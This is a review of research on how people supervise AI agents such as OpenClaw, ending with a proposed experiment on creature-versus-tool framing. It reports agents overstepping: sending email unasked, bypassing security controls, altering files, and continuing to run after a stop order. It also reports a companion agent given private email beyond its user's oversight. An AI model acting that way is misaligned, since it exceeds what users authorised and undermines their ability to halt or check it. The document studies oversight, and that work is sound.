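Ma and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026, a period that includes the craze in China. A language model picked out first-person accounts and labelled 73,093 of them by the value at stake for the writer, such as autonomy, privacy or affordability. It labelled the value "met" if the post described it as supported, as 55% of posts did. In 44,767 posts, the writer also reported a consequence of using the agent.

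| Consequence | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 68% |
| Money and other resources spent | 6,955 | 35% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29% |
| Harm, actual or expected | 1,026 | 11% |

Writers were mostly content with what the agent delivered but mostly unhappy about supervising it. Some of this contrast comes from how the posts were labeled. A post counted under harm only if the writer reported or expected harm, so few of those posts could be cheerful. People also seldom write about supervision that goes smoothly. Supervision was the main consequence in only 4% of these posts.

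Some users kept expanding what the agent could do. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Another asked how to stop a Mac Mini from requesting permission for things they had already told the agent to do, and worried that they "haven't set things up correctly". Users who see a permission prompt as a sign of faulty set-up have a reason to turn prompts off. Other users kept a single firm rule, such as "nothing sends without a human". Users tended to describe checks before or after the work as easy, and to resent being asked questions during it.

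These percentages are shares of posts, not people, and one person could have written many of the posts. The writers were also early adopters who chose to post. The language model's labels were less reliable for rare categories, and the people who checked them could see the model's answers first. Ma and colleagues draw no conclusions about trust calibration because they couldn't tell from a post how reliable the agent was. They also did not record what users called their agents. They searched for the product's three names, so they would have missed a post that mentioned only "my lobster".

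*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) reports a survey from the same months that asked 436 people who had used OpenClaw whether they intended to continue. In Du's model, people who find the agent intelligent, personalised and better than the alternatives form a favourable attitude, which makes them want to keep using it. Worries about privacy, risk and how the agent reaches its results lead to distrust, which makes them less inclined to continue. The data fitted the model, but a single questionnaire can't establish what caused what.

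The model did not include playfulness, cuteness or attachment. The closest items were about personalisation, such as whether OpenClaw adjusts to the user's preferences. "Raising" an agent promises something similar, but ordinary software such as spam filters also adapts to its users. Du did not ask what access people had granted or how they checked the agent's work. Most respondents had a postgraduate degree, so they are a poor guide to the retirees in the Shenzhen queue.

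### The email nobody previewed

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for the first time. The students did five everyday tasks on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
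| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that users regret an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. The assignment check had higher stakes but caused no such reaction, probably because the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the study doesn't show whether students minded that the email was irreversible, that another person would see it, or both.

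The evidence for regret without error is weaker than the name suggests, because the email also had the lowest success rating and some students may have disliked what it said. Calling the sending "unauthorised" is also debatable, because the task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have paused for a review.

The students' wish to approve the agent's actions beforehand varied by more than two points between tasks, even though the agent's name and appearance stayed the same. The task therefore matters a great deal, but a nickname could still raise or lower all five ratings together.

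Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about a wider range of tasks. Each person read nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People wanted the AI to do everything in 15% of cases and nothing in 16%. They were most eager to delegate travel and communication, and least eager to delegate mental health and emotional support.

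Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before, expected to save money, or liked the idea of AI taking the lead. They wanted to delegate less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Once the researchers allowed for these factors, concern about privacy made no detectable difference.

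If a playful description raises trust, these results suggest it could also make people delegate more. But people answered questions about trust and delegation in the same questionnaire, so someone who simply likes AI would score high on both. Wheeler and colleagues illustrated every scenario but left the agent out of the pictures to avoid giving it a particular appearance. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study provides no evidence about framing.

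They conclude that people often favour bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps some control. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did, while 48% included a request for it to carry out the task itself. Respondents were asked how the AI should do the task, so some may have taken oversight for granted. Others may not have thought of it, and would be unlikely to look for an approval setting.

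### Two forums and two ideas of control

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans mostly watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said his own OpenClaw agent built it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that security researchers traced its agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to *Governance by Design* (2026).

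*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared 2,733 posts and comments from the first week or so of the Reddit forums for OpenClaw and Moltbook. People in both forums talked about human control. In the OpenClaw forum, this meant permissions, spending limits and ways to contain failures. In the Moltbook forum, Shi and DiFranzo interpreted it as working out whether agents were what they seemed and who was responsible for what they said.

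This suggests that thinking of agents as characters could shift attention from their permissions to their personalities. But someone who only watches Moltbook has no permissions to set, so the difference may come from the products rather than from how people picture agents. The data also give little support to the idea that personalities distract people from permissions. A statistical model sorted the threads from both forums into three topics, which one analyst then labelled, and 79% of the Moltbook threads fell under "reliability and execution risk", not trust or identity. Posts about security and privacy received the most votes in the Moltbook forum, so an interest in agents as characters doesn't seem to stop people worrying about safety.

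### Companions with a life of their own

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied AI friends or partners that have an agent's memory, timers and tools, which they call agentic companions. They first examined the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, one of which was OpenClaw.

Companion and assistant programs work in much the same way. Many have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the language model when the user hasn't written. In a companion called pulse, the model can then explore, create something, contact the user or rest. The software saves a note about the episode even if the model chose to rest, so the companion may later tell the user about its day. An assistant called Sentient uses idle time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user. Background activity can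 therefore look like routine maintenance or like an inner life, depending on what developers have the model write down.

Users can't tell from conversation which of a companion's limits will hold. In the companion Miru, code checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering a message. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model produces a special marker for staying silent. Feng and colleagues read the programs but did not run them, so they can't say how often unwanted messages get through.

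They then interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the AI as a romantic partner and one as a friend and assistant. Six had no programming experience when they started. By their own accounts, nine had given their companions tools that act on files, services or devices, and five had set up a way for the companion to observe them or their surroundings. The researchers had looked for people who customised their systems, which may explain these high numbers.

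The women knew how their companions worked but still saw each one as someone with a will of its own. P10 had set a timer to wake hers. After one wake-up, the companion looked up a school she had once said she regretted not attending, and she was moved. She said that "waking him up was programmed", but saw what he did next as his own decision. Feng and colleagues argue that people see autonomy at exactly the point where the code leaves a choice to the model. If so, explaining the mechanism to users won't necessarily make an agent seem less alive.

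Affection also influenced what the women built. P9 said that she first used Claude to satisfy her own desires. She built a "desire system", a file where it could record wishes of its own, only after she came to see it as a partner. Otherwise, she asked, "Why would I care what he was thinking?" This is the clearest account in these studies of a user changing an agent's set-up after coming to see the agent differently. However, it depends on one person's memory, and a file of wishes doesn't give an agent access to anything new.

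P10 went further and connected an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals by himself. Forwarding the letters by hand would have been easier, but she wanted him to be able to "keep some things private from me". She deliberately widened his access and gave up oversight because she thought a partner was entitled to private letters. Complacency and cuteness are poor explanations for this choice, since she was neither inattentive nor unaware of the risk. The companion used the tool only a few times, and it is unclear from the interview whether she ever read the messages or what limits he had.

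Some of the women also took their companions' requests into account. P3 deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, after her companion complained that it was too controlling. P10 did not want a camera, even one that kept its images on her own devices, because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner. But she said she might consider one pointed elsewhere if her partner strongly requested it. People don't usually negotiate with a tool about its permissions. Feng and colleagues raise the concern that a company could exploit this willingness to negotiate by making its companions better at asking.

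Yet these women did set limits. P6's companion needed her confirmation before paying for a takeaway. P9 rarely interfered with what hers wrote, but she had it delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. Despite her affection for her companion, P1 restricted it to reading files, but only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

The interviews provide evidence that affection can lead people to supervise an agent less, but not of how often this happens. Nobody interviewed people who had built the same tools for an agent they weren't attached to, and nobody checked the women's accounts against their systems. The women also saw their companions mostly as partners, not as pets or children. Respect for a partner's privacy may not carry over to an agent seen as a pet or child, since few people think a pet is entitled to secrets and parents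 expect to keep an eye on a toddler. It might carry over later if the owner comes to see the agent as grown up.

Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise they call protective visibility. Users could leave a companion's diary unread, but they should always be able to inspect and correct what the companion records about them and any action it takes that affects other people. The rule about actions would cover P10's email tool, because the companion's letters went to real people.

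### Babysitting and raising

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a programmer's complaint that begins "I babysit most of [the agent]'s actions" and says that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. The researchers paraphrased the post, so "babysit" may not be the programmer's own word, and they did not count how many people use it. Even so, the example shows that a metaphor of care can describe both close supervision and resentment of it.

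"Babysitting" an agent and "raising" one both cast the user as a carer, but they suggest different attitudes to supervision. A babysitter can't safely look away and is glad to go home, while someone raising a child or an animal accepts the work because they expect it to learn. If these metaphors influence behaviour, a user who is "babysitting" an agent is likely to check it closely but look for any way to stop, such as doing the job themselves or turning off the prompts. A user who is "raising" one is likely to put up with the checking for longer, then relax when the agent seems to have learned. A researcher who tested only one of these words could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about nurturing frames in general.

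Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding, and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. These posts reported 6,623 separate failures. Users complained more often about agents taking a consequential step without asking (276 failures) than about agents asking when they should have carried on (81), though Reddit posts are a poor measure of how often either happens.

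The researchers also surveyed 73 frequent users of agents, almost half of them software engineers. Each judged five types of failure. The types they considered most serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that such failures are manageable. People with the worst experiences may also have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of the survey.

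Users' memories are also a poor record of what went wrong. When first asked for an example of a failure, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had encountered it. Lobster owners asked an open question about their agents' mistakes would probably report only a fraction of them.

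### Stated caution and actual behaviour

In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose preventing it by restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it leaned towards rewriting the agent's instructions or checking its work more. More checking increases oversight if they keep it up. New instructions are a weaker safeguard because an agent can lose them, as Summer Yue's did.

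Software developers also say they want more control than they have. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56% wanted finer-grained limits on what an agent can do or use. One interviewee found individual permission requests easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once it could bypass them. Another said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims", a doubt that asking only about trust would miss.

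The students who used OpenClaw strongly wanted to approve an email before it was sent, whereas Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt they see. Someone could sensibly want to preview a finished email, which takes seconds to read and can't be taken back, and still approve routine commands without checking them closely. The high approval rate may also reflect approval fatigue, which Anthropic warned of and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists as a risk with OpenClaw. The students never had the option of a preview, so nobody knows whether they would still have read it carefully by the fiftieth email.

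People can also sound more relaxed than they are. P6 said her companion could "act freely" apart from spending money, but she reviewed its activity logs afterwards.

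## How the effect of framing could be measured

A study of framing should mainly record what people do, because someone who says her agent can "act freely" may still read its logs. An experiment could give people the same agent under different descriptions, then count what they let it do and what they stop. Yan's simulated day, Anthropic's planted command and the trial of job labels already provide most of the parts, but nobody has combined them to test the description of an agent as a creature to raise.

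### What to count

Participants would set up an agent, choose which accounts to connect, and supervise it through two sessions of errands. The researchers would plant some instances of the agent overreaching. The software would record six outcomes.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted scope | Accounts connected ÷ accounts offered; kinds of action allowed ÷ kinds offered | A weather app counts as much as a bank |
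| Auto-approved share | Actions run without asking ÷ all actions the agent took | The product's default |
| Time per prompt | Median seconds from the prompt appearing to the click | People leave prompts open while they do something else |
| Overreach blocked | Planted overreach stopped ÷ planted overreach attempted | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |
| Legitimate actions blocked | Legitimate actions refused ÷ legitimate actions attempted | Nobody refuses the most obviously harmless ones |
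| Time to stop | Seconds from the first harmful action until the agent halts | Some people never stop it |

Each account should be weighted by its sensitivity, because people care much more about some accounts than others. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes research in which people were least willing to share data for finance tasks, at 22%. They would let an assistant check the weather for a trip but resisted letting it fetch passport scans from cloud storage. To set the weights, a separate group could rate the sensitivity of each account beforehand.

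*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used written scenarios to study the permission decisions of 205 people. Scenarios are inexpensive, but participants face no consequences for a careless answer. A more realistic study would show people a set-up screen offering to connect their own email and calendar, record who clicks "connect", and substitute a test account before any data is transferred.

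The system in the same paper predicted people's decisions with 66.9% accuracy, which improved by 10.8% when it also had that person's answers to one to four earlier queries. Participants should therefore make a few permission decisions before they see any description of the agent, so that researchers can reduce noise by accounting for each person's existing habits.

A study should record both when the user first tries to stop the agent and when the agent halts. The time to the first attempt measures attention, while the time to the halt also depends on the stop button. Summer Yue, for example, ordered her agent to stop within minutes, but it kept running until she reached the computer. People who never stop the agent should stay in the analysis as "still running at the end of the session", because leaving them out would remove the least watchful users.

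Researchers also have to decide what counts as overreach. After the simulated day, Yan had participants review the actions that had run and mark each as acceptable, unwanted or uncertain. A similar review would identify planted actions that users welcomed, such as the call to the airport. But people may defend what they have just approved, so independent raters should judge the same actions in advance.

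### One agent, five descriptions

The basic study compares how closely people supervise an agent they set up as a creature to raise, an employee, or a tool. If supervision differs between the creature and tool groups, the picture and nurturing language together have an effect. Comparing the employee and tool groups tests whether a job title is enough to loosen supervision. Comparing the creature and employee groups tests whether the kind of character matters, since both descriptions give the agent one.

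The experiment needs two more descriptions to test "cute" and "cared for" in separate arms, because they could have opposite effects. A cute face might make people overlook risks, while feeling responsible for a clumsy young animal might make them watch it. Suppose cuteness lowers the share of dangers people catch by four percentage points and caring raises it by four. The creature group would then do as well as the tool group, and researchers would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

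| | User "configures" it | User "raises" it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain icon | Tool | Plain program to raise |
| Cartoon animal | Tool with a cute mascot | Creature to raise |

The employee framing brings the number of arms to five. Participants in every arm should spend the same ten minutes on set-up and correct the same practice errors, whether the task is labelled "teaching" or "configuring". Otherwise, those who raise an agent would also know more about its mistakes. This design tests the effect of the language of care; testing the effect of the effort would require another arm in which participants receive an agent that is already trained.

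The agent must behave identically in every arm of the experiment. Shambaugh suspected that the MJ Rathbun agent's personality file had affected its behavior, so researchers should keep the description out of anything the model reads, or script the agent's actions and messages in advance. Every description should also give the agent the same name and the same start date, today. In the job-label experiment, the AI employee had six months' service and the tool was new, so the label was not the only difference between them.

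Half of each group would get a reliable agent, which completes, say, 19 of 20 ordinary errands correctly, and the other half would get an unreliable one, which completes 15. Both agents would face the same planted dangers. Comparing the two halves would show whether people respond to evidence of reliability. If the tool group checks the unreliable agent much more than the reliable one, and the creature group checks both about equally, the creature framing has made people worse at matching their trust to an agent's reliability. If the creature group checks more from the first errand, before either agent has made a mistake, its members probably expected mistakes.

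The last factor is the default setting. Half the participants would start with an agent that asks before each action and half with one that acts first. The setting would stay locked for the first session, because if participants could turn the prompts off, those who did would no longer be comparable with those who left them on. In the second session, anyone could change it, and researchers would use the share of auto-approved actions to identify who did. Including this factor would let researchers compare the effect of the agent's name with the effect of its default setting. Participants whose agent acts first would have no requests to refuse, so researchers would count how often they interrupt it instead.

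Participants may guess the study's purpose, especially if the agent is presented as a cartoon lobster that asks to be fed. Each participant should therefore see only one description of the agent, and the study should have a neutral title such as "everyday tasks with an AI assistant". At the end, researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about.

### Why catch rates mislead

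Suppose the experiment produced these results, which are invented.

| | Creature group | Tool group |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked (hits) | 10% | 20% |
| Safe actions blocked (false alarms) | 2% | 6% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Criterion, *c* | 1.67 | 1.20 |

People whose agent is framed as a "creature" catch half as many dangerous actions, but they also refuse only a third as many safe ones, so they may be just as good at telling the two apart.

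Signal detection theory separately measures how well users can tell dangerous actions from safe ones and how readily they refuse. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each action gives the user some impression of danger, and that the user refuses when the impression is strong enough. Dangerous actions give stronger impressions on average than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the user refuses, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

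*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)] ÷ 2

*z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(10%) is −1.28 and *z*(2%) is −2.05. The creature group's sensitivity is −1.28 + 2.05 = 0.77, and its criterion is (1.28 + 2.05) ÷ 2 = 1.67. The framing has made people less ready to refuse but has barely changed their ability to recognise danger.

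Whether that is bad depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the tool group would block 10 more dangerous actions than the creature group (20 against 10), but also 396 more safe ones (594 against 198). Its extra caution is worthwhile only if allowing one dangerous action does more harm than blocking about 40 safe ones. That is easily true of a wiped mailbox but probably not of a badly worded calendar entry. If one action in 20 were dangerous, that threshold would drop to about eight.

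A higher criterion can mean that people have become more permissive or that they have stopped reading the prompts. In the invented example, if people in the tool group read only half of their prompts and approved the rest unseen, their hits would fall to 10% and their false alarms to 3%. Their sensitivity would then be 0.60 and their criterion 1.58, close to the creature group's result. Time per prompt helps to tell the two explanations apart, because people who aren't reading should produce a cluster of approvals within a second or so of the prompt appearing.

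Something similar happened in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of help from an AI or none. People who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the criterion scale. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

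Research on misinformation shows that a change in criterion can easily be mistaken for a skill. Bad News is a game meant to help players recognise fake news. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, players don't typically get better at telling true headlines from false ones, and a reanalysis of earlier studies found that they became more conservative in their answers. A player who is more inclined to doubt every headline will reject more real news as well as more fake news.

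The same problem appears in a browser game where players approve or block a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from the game. It reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

About 34% of the commands in that game were threats, far more than in ordinary work. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* notes evidence that the ratio of true to false items can change the results of such experiments. Dangerous actions should therefore be rare in the new study, perhaps seven in 140. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when every action needed their approval, so 140 prompts would take them less than 20 minutes.

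The safe actions also need to be hard to distinguish from the dangerous ones. If most of them are as obviously harmless as searching the inbox, nearly everyone will approve them and sensitivity will look high. Each planted dangerous action should be paired with a legitimate one that differs in a single detail. For example, the agent could delete an old timesheet in both cases, with the user having asked for the deletion in only one.

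With so few dangerous actions, researchers shouldn't calculate sensitivity separately for each person. Someone who blocks nothing has a hit rate of zero, for which *z* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. A participant who approves all seven dangerous and all 133 safe actions then has a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 134, which give a sensitivity of about 1.14. The correction would therefore make this person look more discerning than either group in the example. It is better to fit one statistical model to everyone's decisions at once, allowing for differences between people and between actions.

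### How many people it takes

Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. Suppose that a creature framing cut this to 9%, a fall of about a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one planted danger per person, each arm needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.136 × 0.864 + 0.09 × 0.91] ÷ (0.136 − 0.09)² ≈ 740 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

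Presenting each person with several planted dangers reduces the number of people needed. Seven decisions by one person provide less information than seven by different people, because a careless person tends to be careless each time. The usual adjustment is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is how strongly they resemble each other. Yan's confidence intervals imply a design effect of about 1.9 for seven decisions, so each person's seven decisions were equivalent to about 3.7 independent ones. The new study would then need 740 ÷ 3.7, or about 200 people per arm.

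That figure is optimistic if catching one danger puts people on guard for the rest. Yan's participants caught about half of the dangers, and how alike decisions are may also differ when people catch 14%. A pilot could check both, but researchers should analyse the first planted danger separately either way.

Only participants in the ask-first half can refuse a prompt, so testing five descriptions with 200 people per description in each half requires 2,000 people. Bedard expected to lose many participants between the survey and the job-label experiment, with 1,400 registrations yielding about 790 usable participants. At that rate, 2,000 usable participants would require about 3,500 registrations. Any attention check should come before people see the description, because a later check could exclude people whom the framing made careless, and they are the best evidence of its effect.

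Even 2,000 people would be too few to tell whether the framing matters more when the agent is unreliable, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one effect of the same size. The researchers should therefore register one main comparison in advance, between the creature and tool framings in the ask-first half, and treat the rest as exploratory. This would help avoid the problem with the job-label experiment, whose most quoted result came from a subgroup.

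### How reliable the agent really is

To say that people trust an agent too much, researchers need to know how much trust it deserves. They decide this themselves in a scripted experiment, but someone has to measure it for a real product.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on errands in a simulated world of businesses and people. Sixty tasks contained traps. For example, the user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved, and the agent should ask before sending it. Matched tasks, in which the user did want the agent to go ahead, prevented an agent from scoring well by refusing everything.

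| | OpenClaw | Fo |
|---|---|---|
| Trap runs in which the agent did nothing the user hadn't agreed to | 74% | 94% |
| Matched runs in which it rightly went ahead | 92% | 91% |
| Errands completed | 42% | 71% |

Olieslagers and colleagues work at Wajo, the company that makes Fo, and they also designed the tasks and the world. They acknowledge that OpenClaw had fewer tools, which explains some of its failures. For example, it had no list for tracking the user's open tasks. The simulated user, a language model, got 11% of its decisions wrong, although they excluded the 32 runs where this changed a grade. The comparison is useful as a method, but a company beating a rival on a test it designed itself is weak evidence about which product is better.

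The 74% also doesn't measure OpenClaw's reliability in daily use, because it comes from tasks designed to make agents overstep. Suppose checking an errand takes a minute and repairing an error takes 30. Checking then saves time if the agent errs on more than one errand in 30. OpenClaw overstepped in 26% of runs on these tasks and Fo in 6%, so checking either agent would save time. If only one errand in ten resembled these tasks and nothing went wrong in the others, the rates would be 2.6% and 0.6%, and checking neither would save time. Researchers therefore need to measure reliability on the same mix of errands that their participants delegate.

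Researchers could then ask participants how many errands out of 100 they expect to go wrong and compare the answers with the measured rate. If the creature group's estimates are accurate but its members still don't check the agent's work, over-trust is not the explanation.

The agent's version also has to stay fixed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability applies only to one deployed set-up, including its model, tools and credentials, and that updating the model or adding a tool can make the claim invalid. The benchmark tested a September 2026 version of OpenClaw, so its results are weak evidence about the program that people queued for in March.

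### Studies of real users

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce weeks of jokes from friends and newspapers, so field studies would have to supplement them. The best option is for a company to randomise its onboarding text. Each new user would be invited to raise a creature, hire an employee or configure a tool, and the software would log the access they grant and how they supervise it over the following months. A large provider could detect small effects. If 40% of users normally connect a mailbox, it would take about 4,200 people in each group to detect a rise to 43%.

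People who dislike the creature framing may abandon the set-up, leaving a more enthusiastic group, so the analysis should include everyone who opened the installer. Paid installers are a harder problem in China, because the person reading the screen may be a freelancer who always picks the same presets. The first screen could ask who is doing the set-up, and identical settings on many machines would reveal some paid installers that the question misses. In a country where people already call the program a lobster, the "tool" group would also know the nickname, so the study would underestimate the effect of the framing.

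Researchers could also compare behaviour before and after a product changes its name, but something else may change at the same time. If Claude Code had been renamed in the week of 14 August, when Anthropic changed its default, the new name would have appeared to cause a collapse in manual approvals. To guard against this, researchers could follow the same users through the renaming and subtract any change in behaviour over the same period among users of a similar product that kept its name. OpenClaw's renamings would be a poor test because it kept its lobster mascot through both. A company that wanted a clear answer could introduce a new name to randomly chosen groups of users in different weeks, with no other update.

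Comparing language communities is the weakest of these designs. Chinese and English speakers run the same program under different idioms, but Chinese users in March 2026 also had subsidies, house calls and official warnings. Comparing Chinese speakers abroad with one another would be somewhat better, because some of them picked up the idiom without the subsidies. Even then, carelessness could influence the choice of words, since someone who already treats the agent as a toy may be more likely to call it a lobster.

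### Planting danger without doing harm

A planted danger deceives the participant, and a badly made one could cause real damage. Anthropic avoided the risk of damage by ensuring that its planted command could never run. Yan had no access to an institutional ethics board, so the simulated day received no formal review. Boston University's board exempted the job-label trial, whose participants only reviewed documents. Researchers who invite people to connect their own mailboxes should go through full review, even if they never open the mailboxes, and should tell participants about the substitution before they leave.

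In a field study, a planted prompt could send a user looking for a break-in that never happened, and could teach people to treat the next real warning as a test. Companies could ask new users for permission to insert occasional harmless tests, much as employers send staff fake phishing emails, and reveal each test as soon as the user responds. Asking for consent would probably make everyone more alert, so catch rates would be too high, but comparing users randomly assigned different descriptions of the agent would still be fair.

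People outside the study have not agreed to take part. A planted prompt may propose an email to the user's landlord, for example, but the software must be unable to send it, even if the user approves.
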